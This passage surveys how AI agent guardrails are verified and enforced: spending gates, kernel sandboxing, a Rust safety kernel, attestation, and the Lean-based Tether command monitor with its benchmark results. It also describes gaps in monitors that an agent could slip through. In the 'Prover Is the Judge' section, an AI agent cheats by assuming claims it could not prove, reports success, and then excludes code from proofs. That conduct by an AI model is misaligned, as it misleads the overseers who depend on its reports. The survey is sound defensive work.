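Both limits apply only to operations chosen the way the test chooses them. Reliability estimates from failure-free tests usually assume that the tests match real use, as in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). An agent looking for a gap in the gate breaks that assumption because it doesn't pick its operations at random.

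### Why Khan calls this evidence and not a proof

Khan calls the tests refinement evidence rather than proof because a proof would have to cover every sequence of operations on any number of runs and keys. Verus would need a model of Rust's standard library for such a proof. The conformance test also can't reveal a mistake if Khan made it in both the gate and the executable copy of the model.

The trusted base includes the Rust compiler, the lock, the code that reads and writes messages, the operating system and the disk. Most faults in these parts would lose or garble a request, and the effect would not happen. Khan sent the server 180,000 malformed messages, and none led to a release. The more dangerous faults would be a reply that changes from a refusal to a release on its way out of the gate, or a hash table that fails to find an effect that a person had rejected.

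The program also differs from the model in that it can lose its records in a crash. To guard against this, an operator can have the gate write releases, rejections and cancellations to disk before it answers. Khan supports this part with a proof sketch and tests that kill and restart the process. If the gate crashes after recording a release but before replying, the wrapper will submit the payment again and the gate will refuse it as a duplicate, so the payment never goes out. All four properties permit this outcome.

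### Making every effect pass through the gate

All of this applies only to effects that reach the gate. Khan built several ways to enforce complete mediation, and each leaves something open:

| Method | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | 22 lines of Python submit each tool's effect to the gate | Any tool that someone forgot to wrap |
| Code checker | Warns about direct calls to known tools | Indirect calls and third-party code |
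| Network namespace | The tool's process has no network route except to the gate | Files, local sockets and shared memory |
| eBPF hooks | The kernel refuses connections to any address except the gate's | Files, local sockets and shared memory |
| seccomp filter | The kernel refuses file writes, local sockets and shared memory | No way to permit writes to only some folders |
| Landlock | The kernel permits writes only in chosen folders | Reading files |

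When wrappers are the only protection and a developer forgets one, the tool works normally and its effects silently skip the gate. The last four methods use kernel enforcement, so the tool fails with an error the first time it tries to act, and the developer discovers the missing wrapper.

Each kernel feature has limits. The eBPF hooks run when a process calls connect or sendmsg, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK_ADDR*, so they probably wouldn't stop traffic on a connection that was already open when the operator attached them. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that filtering system calls "isn't a sandbox" and is only a tool for building one. Programs that use Landlock commonly drop any restriction the running kernel doesn't support, as Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* recommends, so the same program can be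 less confined on a server with an older kernel. Khan's Landlock test guards against this by first confirming that the kernel blocks a forbidden write.

These methods work only on Linux, and they depend on a kernel that has no proof like seL4's. They don't stop a tool that gains administrator rights or exploits a kernel bug.

The two network methods can also block payments that the gate has released. SoundGate only returns a verdict, and the wrapper then carries out the effect from inside the tool's process. If that process can reach only the gate, it can't contact the payment provider. Khan's tests did not run into this problem because their effects were harmless local stand-ins. A real deployment would need another program, outside the restricted process, to check that the gate had released each payment and then make it. Neither the proofs nor the conformance tests cover that program.

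## A safety kernel rewritten in Rust and the evidence of which build runs

Khan had a verified model to test SoundGate against, but ARYA Labs compared its safety kernel, released in June 2026, with an older program. The kernel is a separate process that authorizes an AI agent's actions, not an operating-system kernel like seL4. Software around the agent sends each proposed action to the kernel, which replies with a signed token that records its decision. ARYA's developers first wrote the kernel in Python. When they ported it to Rust, they treated any difference in behaviour as a possible security flaw and did not switch until the two versions matched.

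### A thousand identical tokens

Two correct kernels would normally give different answers to the same request, because each token contains the current time and a nonce, a random number that helps detect reuse. The developers therefore gave both versions the same signing key and used a test-only flag to fix the clock and the nonce. They compared the tokens byte by byte, excluding the nonce, the time of issue, the expiry time and an identifier for the outcome.

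A random generator produced 1,000 test requests from a fixed seed, a number that determines all the generator's choices. A reviewer can repeat the test exactly by using the same seed. The Python and Rust versions gave identical output for every request. The developers also tried 17 kinds of attack, such as forged caller roles, expired tokens and missing passwords. Both versions rejected all 17 with the same status codes and reasons.

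The comparison ignored the expiry time, which is odd because the clock was fixed and both versions should have calculated the same one. If the Rust version had confused seconds with milliseconds, a token meant to last five minutes would have lasted three and a half days. The comparison could have missed this, unless it included a signature that covers the expiry time. The test-only flag is another weakness, because such a flag usually changes what the Rust compiler builds. The program that passed the test was therefore probably not quite the one that went into production.

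By the rule of three, 1,000 matches in a row put the divergence rate below about 0.3 percent for requests like those the generator produces. This bound assumes the developers hadn't already used the same requests to find and fix differences. Rerunning the test with the same seed tests no new requests.

The Python kernel had no proof of correctness, so the 1,000 matches show only that the two versions behave the same. The attack tests show a little more, because a kernel should reject a forged token regardless of what the Python version did.

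### Nine divergences after deployment

ARYA kept comparing the versions after the switch. Whenever a developer proposes a code change, an automatic job runs a sample of the test cases. A separate daily job runs all of them against the live Rust program and the Python component that still handles policy, over the same network interface that real clients use. The first daily run after deployment found nine divergences that the sampled job had missed. They were of five kinds:

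- what happens when something registers with the kernel a second time
- the reason the kernel gives for a decision
- how it handles a malformed request
- the decision itself
- the order in which it makes its checks.

Some of these differences may be harmless. If a request has both a wrong password and a malformed body, the kernel refuses it whichever check comes first, though a different error message could mislead a client that uses the message to decide whether to retry. A different decision is much more serious. ARYA doesn't report how many differences were of each kind or whether the Rust version ever allowed something it should have denied.

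The developers sorted the nine into faults in the Rust code that receives requests, bugs in the Rust logic, and test cases whose expected results were out of date. They recorded what they did about each.

ARYA attributes the missed divergences to sampling. If the job picked a tenth of the cases at random each time and nine cases would diverge, the chance of missing all nine would be about 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. Over ten jobs with fresh samples, it would fall below one in 10,000. Sampling is therefore a good explanation only if the samples were very small, the job kept picking the same cases, or the divergences were recent. The daily run also differed in using the live program and its real interface. Some of the faults were in the code that receives requests, which a test can miss if it calls the kernel's logic directly.

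The test case counts are also confusing. ARYA reports 1,000 cases for the release test but later says the daily set had "grown to" 570. These are probably different sets, in which case the release test may never have included the cases that failed later.

AWS compared its engines on live customer requests before it switched. ARYA's daily run replays stored cases, so it can't reveal a divergence on a request outside that set.

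### Proving a function in the production code

ARYA also used Kani to prove properties of the Rust code itself. Kani checks a Rust function against stated conditions for every possible input within set bounds. The production program calls the same function that Kani checked, so there is no separate model that could come to differ from the code.

The function belongs to a circuit breaker, the part of the client software that stops sending requests to a kernel that keeps failing. Normally the breaker is closed and requests go through. After failures it opens and blocks all requests until a waiting period has passed. In the half-open state, it lets through a single trial request to test whether the kernel has recovered. The function takes the breaker's state and two yes-or-no values for whether the waiting period is over and whether a trial request is in progress. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible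 inputs.

| State | Condition | Inputs covered | May the client contact the kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | any | 4 | yes |
| Open | waiting period not over | 2 | no |
| Open | waiting period over | 2 | yes |
| Half-open | trial request in progress | 2 | no |
| Half-open | no trial request in progress | 2 | yes |

An ordinary test can try all 12 inputs, and ARYA's test suite does. The proof therefore adds little assurance beyond that test.

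The proof also covers less than the phrase "production decision function" suggests. The function decides whether the client may query the kernel, and the kernel then decides whether the agent may act. The proof would still hold if the kernel approved every payment. ARYA acknowledges that it has tested but not proved the code that evaluates policies and the code that signs and checks tokens.

The proof also doesn't cover the code that calculates the two yes-or-no values, which uses a clock and a lock. If that code measures the waiting period incorrectly, the function's result can be wrong even though its logic is correct. If two threads could both read "no trial request in progress" before either recorded its own, both requests would go through, much as Khan's three sub-agents all read the same budget. Only the lock prevents this, and Kani checked the function without it.

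ARYA used the solver Z3 for a broader theorem about a model of how the parts of the gate combine:

gate passes and configuration is fail-closed ⟹ kernel allowed the action and no communication error occurred

In a fail-closed configuration, an error leads to a refusal. The model also includes a fail-open configuration, which the theorem doesn't cover. An operator who relies on the theorem would have to show which configuration is running as well as which program.

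### Signed digests and reproducible builds

A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so changing even one byte of the gate's binary changes its digest. If an operator signs the digest of an approved build, anyone with a copy of the binary can check that it is the file the operator approved.

The signature doesn't show which source code the binary came from. Arko and Asad (2026) point out in *Kettle* that release records like this "prove only that some system made a statement". An attacker who controls the build machine can add code during compilation without changing the public source, and the operator will then sign the altered binary as usual.

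Reproducible builds let outsiders detect this. The developers arrange the build so that the same source, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. Anyone can then rebuild the gate and compare digests. Making a build reproducible takes some care, because compilers and packaging tools often insert the date, the name of the build folder or the order in which the disk listed the files.

A matching rebuild shows only that the binary came from the published source. The source could still violate the policy, a compiler bug could produce the same wrong instructions for everyone who rebuilds with that compiler, and the operator could be running a different binary.

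### Attestation of a running guardrail

Hardware attestation gives evidence about what is running on a remote machine. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which even the machine's operating system can't read or change. When the program loads, the hardware calculates a digest of it, called the measurement, and signs a report containing the measurement. The signing key traces back to the chip maker or cloud provider. A user checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.

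*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* applies this to an agent whose developer wants to keep its workings private. An open-source program containing the guardrail loads first, and the hardware measures it. The program then loads the private agent and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. The signed report for each reply also includes a digest of the user's input and the agent's response, so a user can check that the published guardrail program produced that reply.

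The researchers tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an enclave on AWS. They changed a line of guardrail code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100 and the response in 100 more, and the user's check detected the change every time. Running inside the enclave made the agent and guardrail 25 to 38 percent slower, and each report added a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the agent.

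A valid report doesn't mean the reply is safe. One guardrail used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and look for harmful replies it accepts. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the measurement covered the code that called the model but not the model itself.

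The private agent loads after the measurement is taken, so the measurement doesn't cover it either. If the measured program lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could disable the guardrail without changing the measurement. The researchers suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts and contain no executable code.

Attestation can also miss changes to settings. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that attestation is evidence of the software's state at launch. If the spending gate reads its $500 limit from a file after launch, an operator can raise the limit to $5,000 without changing the measurement. The gate could instead have the limit built in, or include the current limit in every signed report.

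Attestation could help block payments that bypass the gate, though it doesn't rule them out. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a technique in which the enclave puts its connection key in the signed report, so that the other side can verify that it is connected to the measured program. If a payment provider accepted payments only over such a connection, a stolen password would no longer be enough to pay without the gate.

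### Linking a measurement to source code

A measurement means little until someone links it to source code. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to do this for 115 enclave deployments from cloud marketplaces and a list of open-source projects. For 88 of them, the source code or a reference measurement wasn't public. Of the other 27, the researchers could reproduce seven from public instructions and three more with help from the developers. They could not reproduce the remaining 105, or 91 percent of the total. Academic projects account for some of these, but only 12 percent of the non-academic deployments were reproducible.

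The obstacles were often small. The measurement of CCF, a Microsoft framework, matched only after its developers supplied the name of their build folder. Enclave versions of the MongoDB database and the Nginx web server create a new security certificate during each build, so no two builds have the same measurement. Tools made for controlled builds seem to help. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used them were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 whose build system Wilde and colleagues couldn't identify. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed said they did not prioritise or consider reproducibility.

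Attested builds let users check a program without rebuilding it. Arko and Asad's tool, Kettle, compiles the program inside an enclave, which signs a record of the source, libraries, tools and the digest of the result. A user then checks one signature and a few digests. Users still need a reason to trust the build enclave, so its image is reproducible from public source.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) applies the same idea to source code that stays private. Outsiders learn only that source code with a certain digest produced the binary. An operator with a secret gate could let an auditor review the source and publish its digest. Users would then rely on the auditor's judgement. Arko and Asad's tool doesn't prove that the compiler is correct, so an attested build of a verified monitor still needs something like CompCert or the seL4 binary check.

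All these reports depend on the hardware keeping its signing keys secret. An earlier attack used a device between the processor and its memory to read the data passing between them. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extended it to newer servers, extracted signing keys, and ran workloads outside the protected environment that still passed attestation. Intel (2025) responded that its enclaves still do not protect against such physical attacks. The attack matters most when the operator owns the server, because the operator is the one users want to check. A developer who rents a machine from AWS has no physical access to it, but users then have to trust AWS.

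### Attesting actions as well as code

Attestation doesn't show that each action was allowed, even with sound hardware and a known program. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, note that an attested enclave can still take an unauthorized sequence of actions. Their system signs a record of every request, decision and effect, and links each record to the previous one by its digest. A checker can then look for an effect that has no matching permission or follows a refusal.

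The checker can examine only what the system recorded. Rhodes and Kang therefore assume that the system records every effect before it happens, and they recommend giving a single component all the credentials needed to cause effects. Their assumption is again complete mediation, which the signatures don't establish.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a related check for agents on supercomputers. It attests to whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the authorized job, and looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster.

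### A published list of differences

Attestation can identify the code that runs, but the theorem may be about something slightly different from that code. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains in unusual detail how its proofs relate to its design. The system protects an agent's long-term memory from planted instructions. Text from web pages and tools stays hidden from the agent until a user or an automatic checker approves it. One theorem, checked in Lean, is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved for that tool.

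Jiang and colleagues include a table that matches the main results about a single user's memory with their names and files in the Lean code. The results about memory shared among many users are proved only on paper. They also list ten differences between the written specification and the Lean model. For example, suppose a tool call needs two approvals and the user grants the first but refuses the second. The specification keeps the first approval for later use, while the Lean model discards it. A proof on paper covers that case, but Lean has not checked it. Two of the other differences make the checked theorem stronger than the specification requires.

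Writing the model also exposed three mistakes in the specification. In one, the system sent the agent an acknowledgment of pasted text. The arrival of a paste alone could have let an attacker influence the agent without the user seeing anything, so the theorem that rules out such hidden influence would have been false.

The list shows an auditor where to look. If the software keeps approvals after an abandoned call, for instance, the auditor knows that the Lean proof doesn't cover them. But the list compares two descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues state that their proofs don't establish that a deployed system follows the model. An operator would need a second list comparing the model with the running code, including its number sizes, error handling and behaviour after a restart.

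A list like this contains only the differences its writers noticed, and it goes out of date when the code changes. Software can check some entries. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a proof about Binder, the part of Linux that passes messages between Android programs. The engineers had to rewrite some data structures in a form their tools could handle, so they added compile-time checks that compare every size and position with those of the real structures in the kernel. If someone changes the layout of the real structures, the build fails until the engineers update their version.

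## A command monitor whose policy runs in Lean

Jiang and colleagues had to list the differences between their specification and their Lean model. One way to avoid a second list, of differences between the model and the code, is to run the model itself. *Tether*, a monitor for agents that run shell commands, does this. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published it in November 2026. Its theorems are about the same Lean definition of the policy that the monitor runs to make decisions. Cedar instead has a Lean model and a separate Rust engine.

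Shell commands are harder to check than tool calls with named arguments. The text of a command that starts a Python script may not show that the script reads files or contacts a server. Tether therefore runs each command in a sandbox and checks what it did. File changes go into a scratch layer on top of the real disk, and a local proxy holds each network request. A component called Isolate records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and translates them into abstract actions such as "copy this file to that one". The Lean monitor checks these actions against the policy. If it allows the actions, the file changes reach the real disk. Otherwise, Isolate discards the changes. A command may need the reply to a network request before it can continue, so the monitor checks each request while the proxy holds it.

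### Labels that follow the data

Tether gives every file and network host a security label. In the policy used for the experiments, each label has a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order) and an integrity level (Trusted or Untrusted). When data from two sources mix, the result takes the more restrictive value for each level. For example, a file that combines (Public, Untrusted) data with (Sensitive, Trusted) data becomes (Sensitive, Untrusted).

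The agent's context, which is the text its language model has seen, also has a label. The main actions change labels as follows:

| Action | Effect on labels |
|---|---|
| Read a file into the context | The context's label rises to cover the file's |
| Write from the context to a file | The file's label rises to cover the context's |
| Copy one file over another | The destination takes the source's label, combined with the label of its own path |
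| Combine several files into one | The same, with the labels of all the sources combined |
| Upload a file | No change, but the policy can check the labels of the file and the context first |

Suppose an agent is working on report.txt, a Public file, on a machine that also holds servers.csv, a Sensitive file. The policy allows uploads to outside hosts only if the file and the context are both Public.

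1. The agent uploads report.txt to GitHub. Both labels are Public, so the monitor allows it.
2. The agent copies servers.csv over report.txt, which becomes Sensitive.
3. The agent repeats the upload from step 1, and the monitor refuses it.

A stateless engine such as Cedar would receive the same request in steps 1 and 3 and return the same answer. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar with temporal logic, can search a log of past events for the copy, but it needs another rule for each extra copy in the chain. Tether needs only one rule because the label carries over to every copy.

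After step 2 the context is still Public, because the agent moved the data without reading it. The agent can therefore upload a different file that it made from a public template. If it had printed servers.csv, the context would have become Sensitive and the monitor would have refused every outside upload for the rest of the run.

### Two of the seven invariants

Let Π(*S*, *a*) be the policy's decision on action *a* in state *S*, and let δ(*S*, *a*) be the state after the action. The monitored system moves to

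- δ(*S*, *a*) if Π(*S*, *a*) = allow
- *S* if Π(*S*, *a*) = deny.

The spending gate's two rules have the same form. The experiments use a policy with 24 rules and seven invariants proved to hold from every initial state.

To state two of them, let *T*₀ and *T*′ be the confidentiality of the context at the start and end of a sequence of allowed actions, and let *c*(*o*) be the initial confidentiality of an item *o*, such as the contents of a file. The notation *o* ⇝ *x* means that data from *o* flows to *x* during the sequence.

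- **No secret access:** if *T*₀ ≤ Sensitive, then *T*′ ≤ Sensitive, and no *o* with *c*(*o*) = Secret has *o* ⇝ context.
- **No exfiltration:** if *o* ⇝ *h* for a host *h* and *c*(*o*) = Secret, then *h* is on the local network. If *o* ⇝ *h* and *c*(*o*) = Sensitive, then *h* is on the local network or is one of the application's own services.

The claim about *T*′ follows by induction. Only reading a file or receiving a network reply can raise the context's label, and the policy blocks both if the data is Secret. The higher of two labels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive.

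The claims about ⇝ are stronger because the definition of ⇝ doesn't use labels. If the copying rule didn't pass on the label, report.txt in the example would stay Public after step 2. Every statement about labels could still be true while the server data left the machine, but the statement about flows would be false, so its proof would fail. The spending gate's proof needed the sum of allowed payments for a similar reason.

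A language model writes the proofs, and Lean checks them. If an invariant is false, the model can instead supply a sequence of actions that breaks it.

The invariants protect only data with the right initial label. Tether's default rules assign labels by matching file names, and a file that matches no rule is labeled Public and Trusted. A password file with an unusual name would get no protection. The policy language also has no numbers, so it can't express the $500 daily limit. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding action counts and rate limits.

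### From system calls to abstract actions

All the theorems are about sequences of abstract actions, but no proof covers Isolate, which produces those actions, so the gap between model and code has moved from the monitor's logic to its input. The unverified script in the study by Kekatos and colleagues was the same kind of weak point.

Linux offers many ways to copy a file. A command can use the cp program, a chain of programs or a kernel call that moves the data directly, and Isolate has to report a copy in each case. If it misses one, the destination keeps its old label and the monitor may allow an upload it should refuse.

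For each process, Isolate keeps a set of the files the process has read, and passes this set on when one process feeds another. When a process writes to a file, the size of the set determines the abstract action:

- no files: write
- one file: copy
- two or more files: combine.

If the process prints something, Isolate reports that the agent has read every file in the set. If the process sends something over the network, Isolate reports every file in the set as uploaded.

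Isolate over-approximates the flow of data by assuming that a program's output depends on every file it has read. System calls show that a program read a file, but not whether its output depends on the contents, and working out the exact flow is undecidable in general. Isolate therefore treats a program that reads ten files and writes only the word "done" as having combined all ten.

Reporting too much flow is safe only if it never lowers a label. A copy replaces the destination's label because it overwrites the old contents. If Isolate reported a copy when a command only added a public line to a sensitive file, the file's label could drop to Public. Isolate therefore counts the destination as one of the sources whenever its old contents remain.

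Every program reads certain system files when it starts. Isolate doesn't report these reads unless someone has modified the files, because they would make the other actions hard to find. Some kernel features move data without the usual read and write calls, and Isolate blocks them.

### Fuzzing the translation

Sistla and colleagues test Isolate with generated workflows. Each test starts from a graph of file operations, for example one in which two labelled files flow through a temporary file into a report, followed by an upload. The test then follows two paths:

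1. It turns the graph directly into the correct sequence of abstract actions.
2. It picks a random Linux mechanism for each operation, writes a shell script that uses them, runs the script in Isolate and takes the actions that Isolate infers.

The Lean monitor processes both sequences from the same initial state, and the test compares the decisions and final labels.

This is differential testing of the translator. Both sequences go through the same monitor, so the test can't reveal a mistake in the monitor. It also can't reveal a way of moving data that is missing from the generator's list.

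Fuzzing and a separate set of adversarial tests together exposed bugs in Isolate, which the team fixed. Early versions, for example, did not handle hard links, which give a file a second name. Sistla and colleagues don't report how many workflows they generated, how many bugs they found or which method found which bug. Without the number of tests, readers can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the remaining error rate.

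### Results on recorded runs

The team replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has system administration tasks, and LinuxArena has software engineering tasks in copies of production environments. In harmless runs the agent does only its main task, and in harmful runs it also pursues a hidden harmful task.

The main test used only runs in which Tether could model every action. For comparison, the team gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model judges each command. The team tested Auto Mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

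| Monitor | Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| Tether | LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, default | MonitoringBenchHonest | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| Auto Mode, default | LinuxArena | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode with policy | MonitoringBenchHonest | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
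| Auto Mode with policy | LinuxArena | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed two of them but raised only a third as many false alarms.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for protected-file edits that the task hadn't asked for, and seven were for requests to hosts it hadn't declared. The policy forbids both, so the monitor was working as designed. The other 17, about 1 percent of the harmless runs, came from over-approximation. For instance, a search through the whole disk opens secret files even if it prints nothing from them.

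The results may be better than they would be on new tasks, because the team refined the policy by replaying benchmark runs and improving its rules until it no longer blocked too much harmless work. They did not use the hidden harmful tasks to configure it. The harmful runs cover at most 85 different hidden tasks, so they are not 344 independent trials.

Sistla and colleagues left out of the main test runs that needed services they couldn't imitate and runs they couldn't replay to the end. Other runs fell outside it because they depend on meaning, such as whether the code an agent writes in a permitted file is harmful, which no data-flow rule can decide. The team put these at 28.2 percent for MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent for LinuxArena. Another 36.3 and 71.5 percent, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can detect and block but can't yet follow in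 detail.

These could be shares of all replayable runs or only of those outside the main test. In the first case, the main test covered about 35 percent of MonitoringBenchHonest and only 6 percent of LinuxArena. An operator could block all background processes and databases, but many software projects need both.

### What the Lean monitor takes on trust

Tether's guarantee depends on these parts:

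- the Linux kernel, which has to confine the sandbox and report system calls correctly
- Isolate, including its tracer and proxy
- the labels and lists of files and hosts that the owner supplies
- Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs
- Lean's compiler and runtime, and the C compiler that turns their code into a binary.

A user can check the monitor's proofs with several proof-checking kernels. Lean comes with five, two of them verified, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference. But *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that applying a proof to a compiled program, such as the monitor, also means trusting the compiler. Using Lean's interpreter wouldn't remove that need, because it runs the compiler's lowest-level intermediate code (Henrik Böving, replying to Locria Cyber, 2022).

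Even a single Lean definition can have two versions. Lean's documentation describes an instruction that makes the compiler replace a function with a different one, usually a faster one, while the kernel still checks proofs against the original. The original is then a model of separate code, and the two can disagree. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a mismatch in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. Given an extremely large starting position, the logical definition returned an empty string and the compiled code returned the whole string. File paths and host names are also strings, but an ordinary path check would be unlikely to use such a position. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

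The Lean compiler has had bugs. Pîrlea (2025) found that in several versions, what one function did depended on whether a similar function had also been compiled. A bug like that could change a monitor's decision without affecting any proof.

The runtime manages memory for every compiled Lean program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a Claude agent ran 105 million fuzzing tests on lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code but found one in the runtime. When a program requested a huge block of memory, the size calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved about 23 bytes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) lists the fix. The tests also crashed the library's archive reader, which has no proofs. The reader trusted a size written in the file, much as Tether's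 monitor trusts the actions it gets from Isolate.

### Making the monitor faster

Rewriting the monitor in Rust might make it faster, but it would bring back the gap between model and code that Tether avoids. The operator would then need a refinement proof or differential tests like Cedar's to connect the two. The speedup might also be small, since the system-call tracer noticeably slowed the experiments. A faster tracer could replace it without changing the Lean monitor.

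Another way to gain speed is to stay in Lean and prove that the faster code gives the same results. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a faster version *f*′ of a Lean function *f*, together with a proof that *f*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*) for every *x*. Any theorem about the results of *f* then also holds for *f*′. The agents produced 92 such rewrites in 17 applications that the team had ported to Lean from languages such as C and Rust. Whole applications ran about 12 percent faster on average, and only 15 of the 92 functions ran faster than the original-language versions.

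A different compiler may give a larger gain. *Semantics-Preserving Compilers via Operadic Algebras and Factorization Algebras* (2026) describes one that translates part of Lean into C++. On a multiplication routine used in cryptography, the C++ code ran 6.1 times as fast as the native Lean version. A monitor built this way would not need a second, handwritten version of the policy, but it would depend on the new translator and a C++ compiler.

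## Bugs that proofs, parity tests and differential tests miss

Tether's proofs don't cover the code that reports to the monitor what each command did, and bugs in verified software seem to be concentrated in code of that kind. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to keep their copies of the data in agreement. IronFleet's developers used Dafny, and those of Verdi and Chapar used Coq.

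Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications and looked for assumptions that might be false. They also tested the systems with a tool that repeats network packets and interrupts disk writes. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs in total:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
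| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the solver had crashed |
| Unverified connecting code | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |

The code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk typically has only a few hundred lines, but nine of its 11 bugs could crash or hang a server.

None of the bugs was in the protocols the computers use to reach agreement, although the team spent more than eight months looking there. The team counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports from four unverified systems. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Still, protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the proofs seem to have prevented protocol bugs.

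IronFleet's specification did not require the server to recognise repeated requests, although the original code did. To demonstrate this gap, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code so that the server no longer recognised them, and Dafny still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included this requirement. A payment gate with the same gap could lose its duplicate check in a later edit, pay an invoice twice and still pass its proof. Deliberately breaking the code and rerunning the proof would expose the gap.

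The build tool's bug was more alarming because it made the tool accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The solver crashed because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries, and the tool stopped reading Dafny's output before it reached the message about the crash. A team can guard against this by regularly checking that its verifier rejects a false theorem.

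### Verified libraries in 2026

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two partly verified cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers.

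Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, had responded to earlier reports by saying that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The two accounts may conflict, depending on whether "verified code" includes the specification. A program can be correct even when its specification is wrong, but the proof then guarantees something other than conformance to the standard.

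Bhargavan also describes nine years of experience with HACL*, an older verified library. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that support 135,000 lines of generated code.

Translation tools can introduce gaps too. Libcrux uses hax to translate Rust code for the prover, and *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies several kinds of mismatch between the Rust source and hax's output.

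In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced OSS-Verify, in which a Claude agent proves that existing test programs for open-source libraries never crash. It covered 239 test programs for 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes. But Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-QED* that each test program typically makes one fixed sequence of calls. In 29 of the libraries, the test programs used on average only 22.1 percent of the available functions, so a proof that these programs never crash does not cover the rest.

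### What tests caught after 49,280 proofs

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for verification. The prover established 49,280 claims about the code. For most modules, these claims rule out only run-time errors such as overflows and reads outside an array. A few modules, such as the hash functions, also have proofs that their results are correct.

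Philipp also ran 1,600 tests, which revealed faults that the proofs had missed. One routine packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the FrodoKEM encryption scheme. The official test cases passed for that version but failed for the larger ones.

Another agent-written program, for the remote-login protocol SSH, swapped two inputs when it calculated its encryption keys. The opening exchange still worked because it doesn't use those keys. The fault appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have passed, since both would have calculated the same wrong keys.

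In an early project, the agent also cheated by telling the prover to assume some claims it couldn't prove, then reporting success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the practice, but the agent then excluded code from the proof in many places. An operator who relies on AI-written proofs should therefore ask for a list of every assumption and exclusion.

### Inputs that tests never or rarely try

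Tests can miss a bug because nobody thought to generate the input that triggers it. Chapar's servers sent updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat packets, but its algorithm assumed reliable delivery. Testing on a quiet network might never reveal the problem. When Fonseca and colleagues deliberately repeated a packet, an old value overwrote a newer one. Chapar's proof missed this bug because it also assumed reliable delivery. Cedar's bug in group membership went undetected because the generators never produced an input that triggered it. The remedy is to list everything the interface accepts and everything the environment can do, and make the generator produce all of it.

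Other inputs that trigger bugs can be generated in testing, but rarely are. The overflow in Lean's runtime described on kirancodes.me is an extreme case, because only the 24 largest of the 2⁶⁴ possible request sizes trigger it. A generator that picked sizes uniformly would hit one of them about once in 8 × 10¹⁷ tries. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the bug if the size recorded for its contents is the largest possible number of bytes.

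Testing the largest and smallest value of each type would catch many such faults, and a solver can cover the values in between. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) reports that CBMC, which checks C code for all inputs within set bounds, found a wraparound in a memory allocator that fuzzing and three run-time checkers had missed. Code can also check its own arithmetic. According to the Lean Language Reference, the Lean runtime now reports an error when a size calculation overflows.

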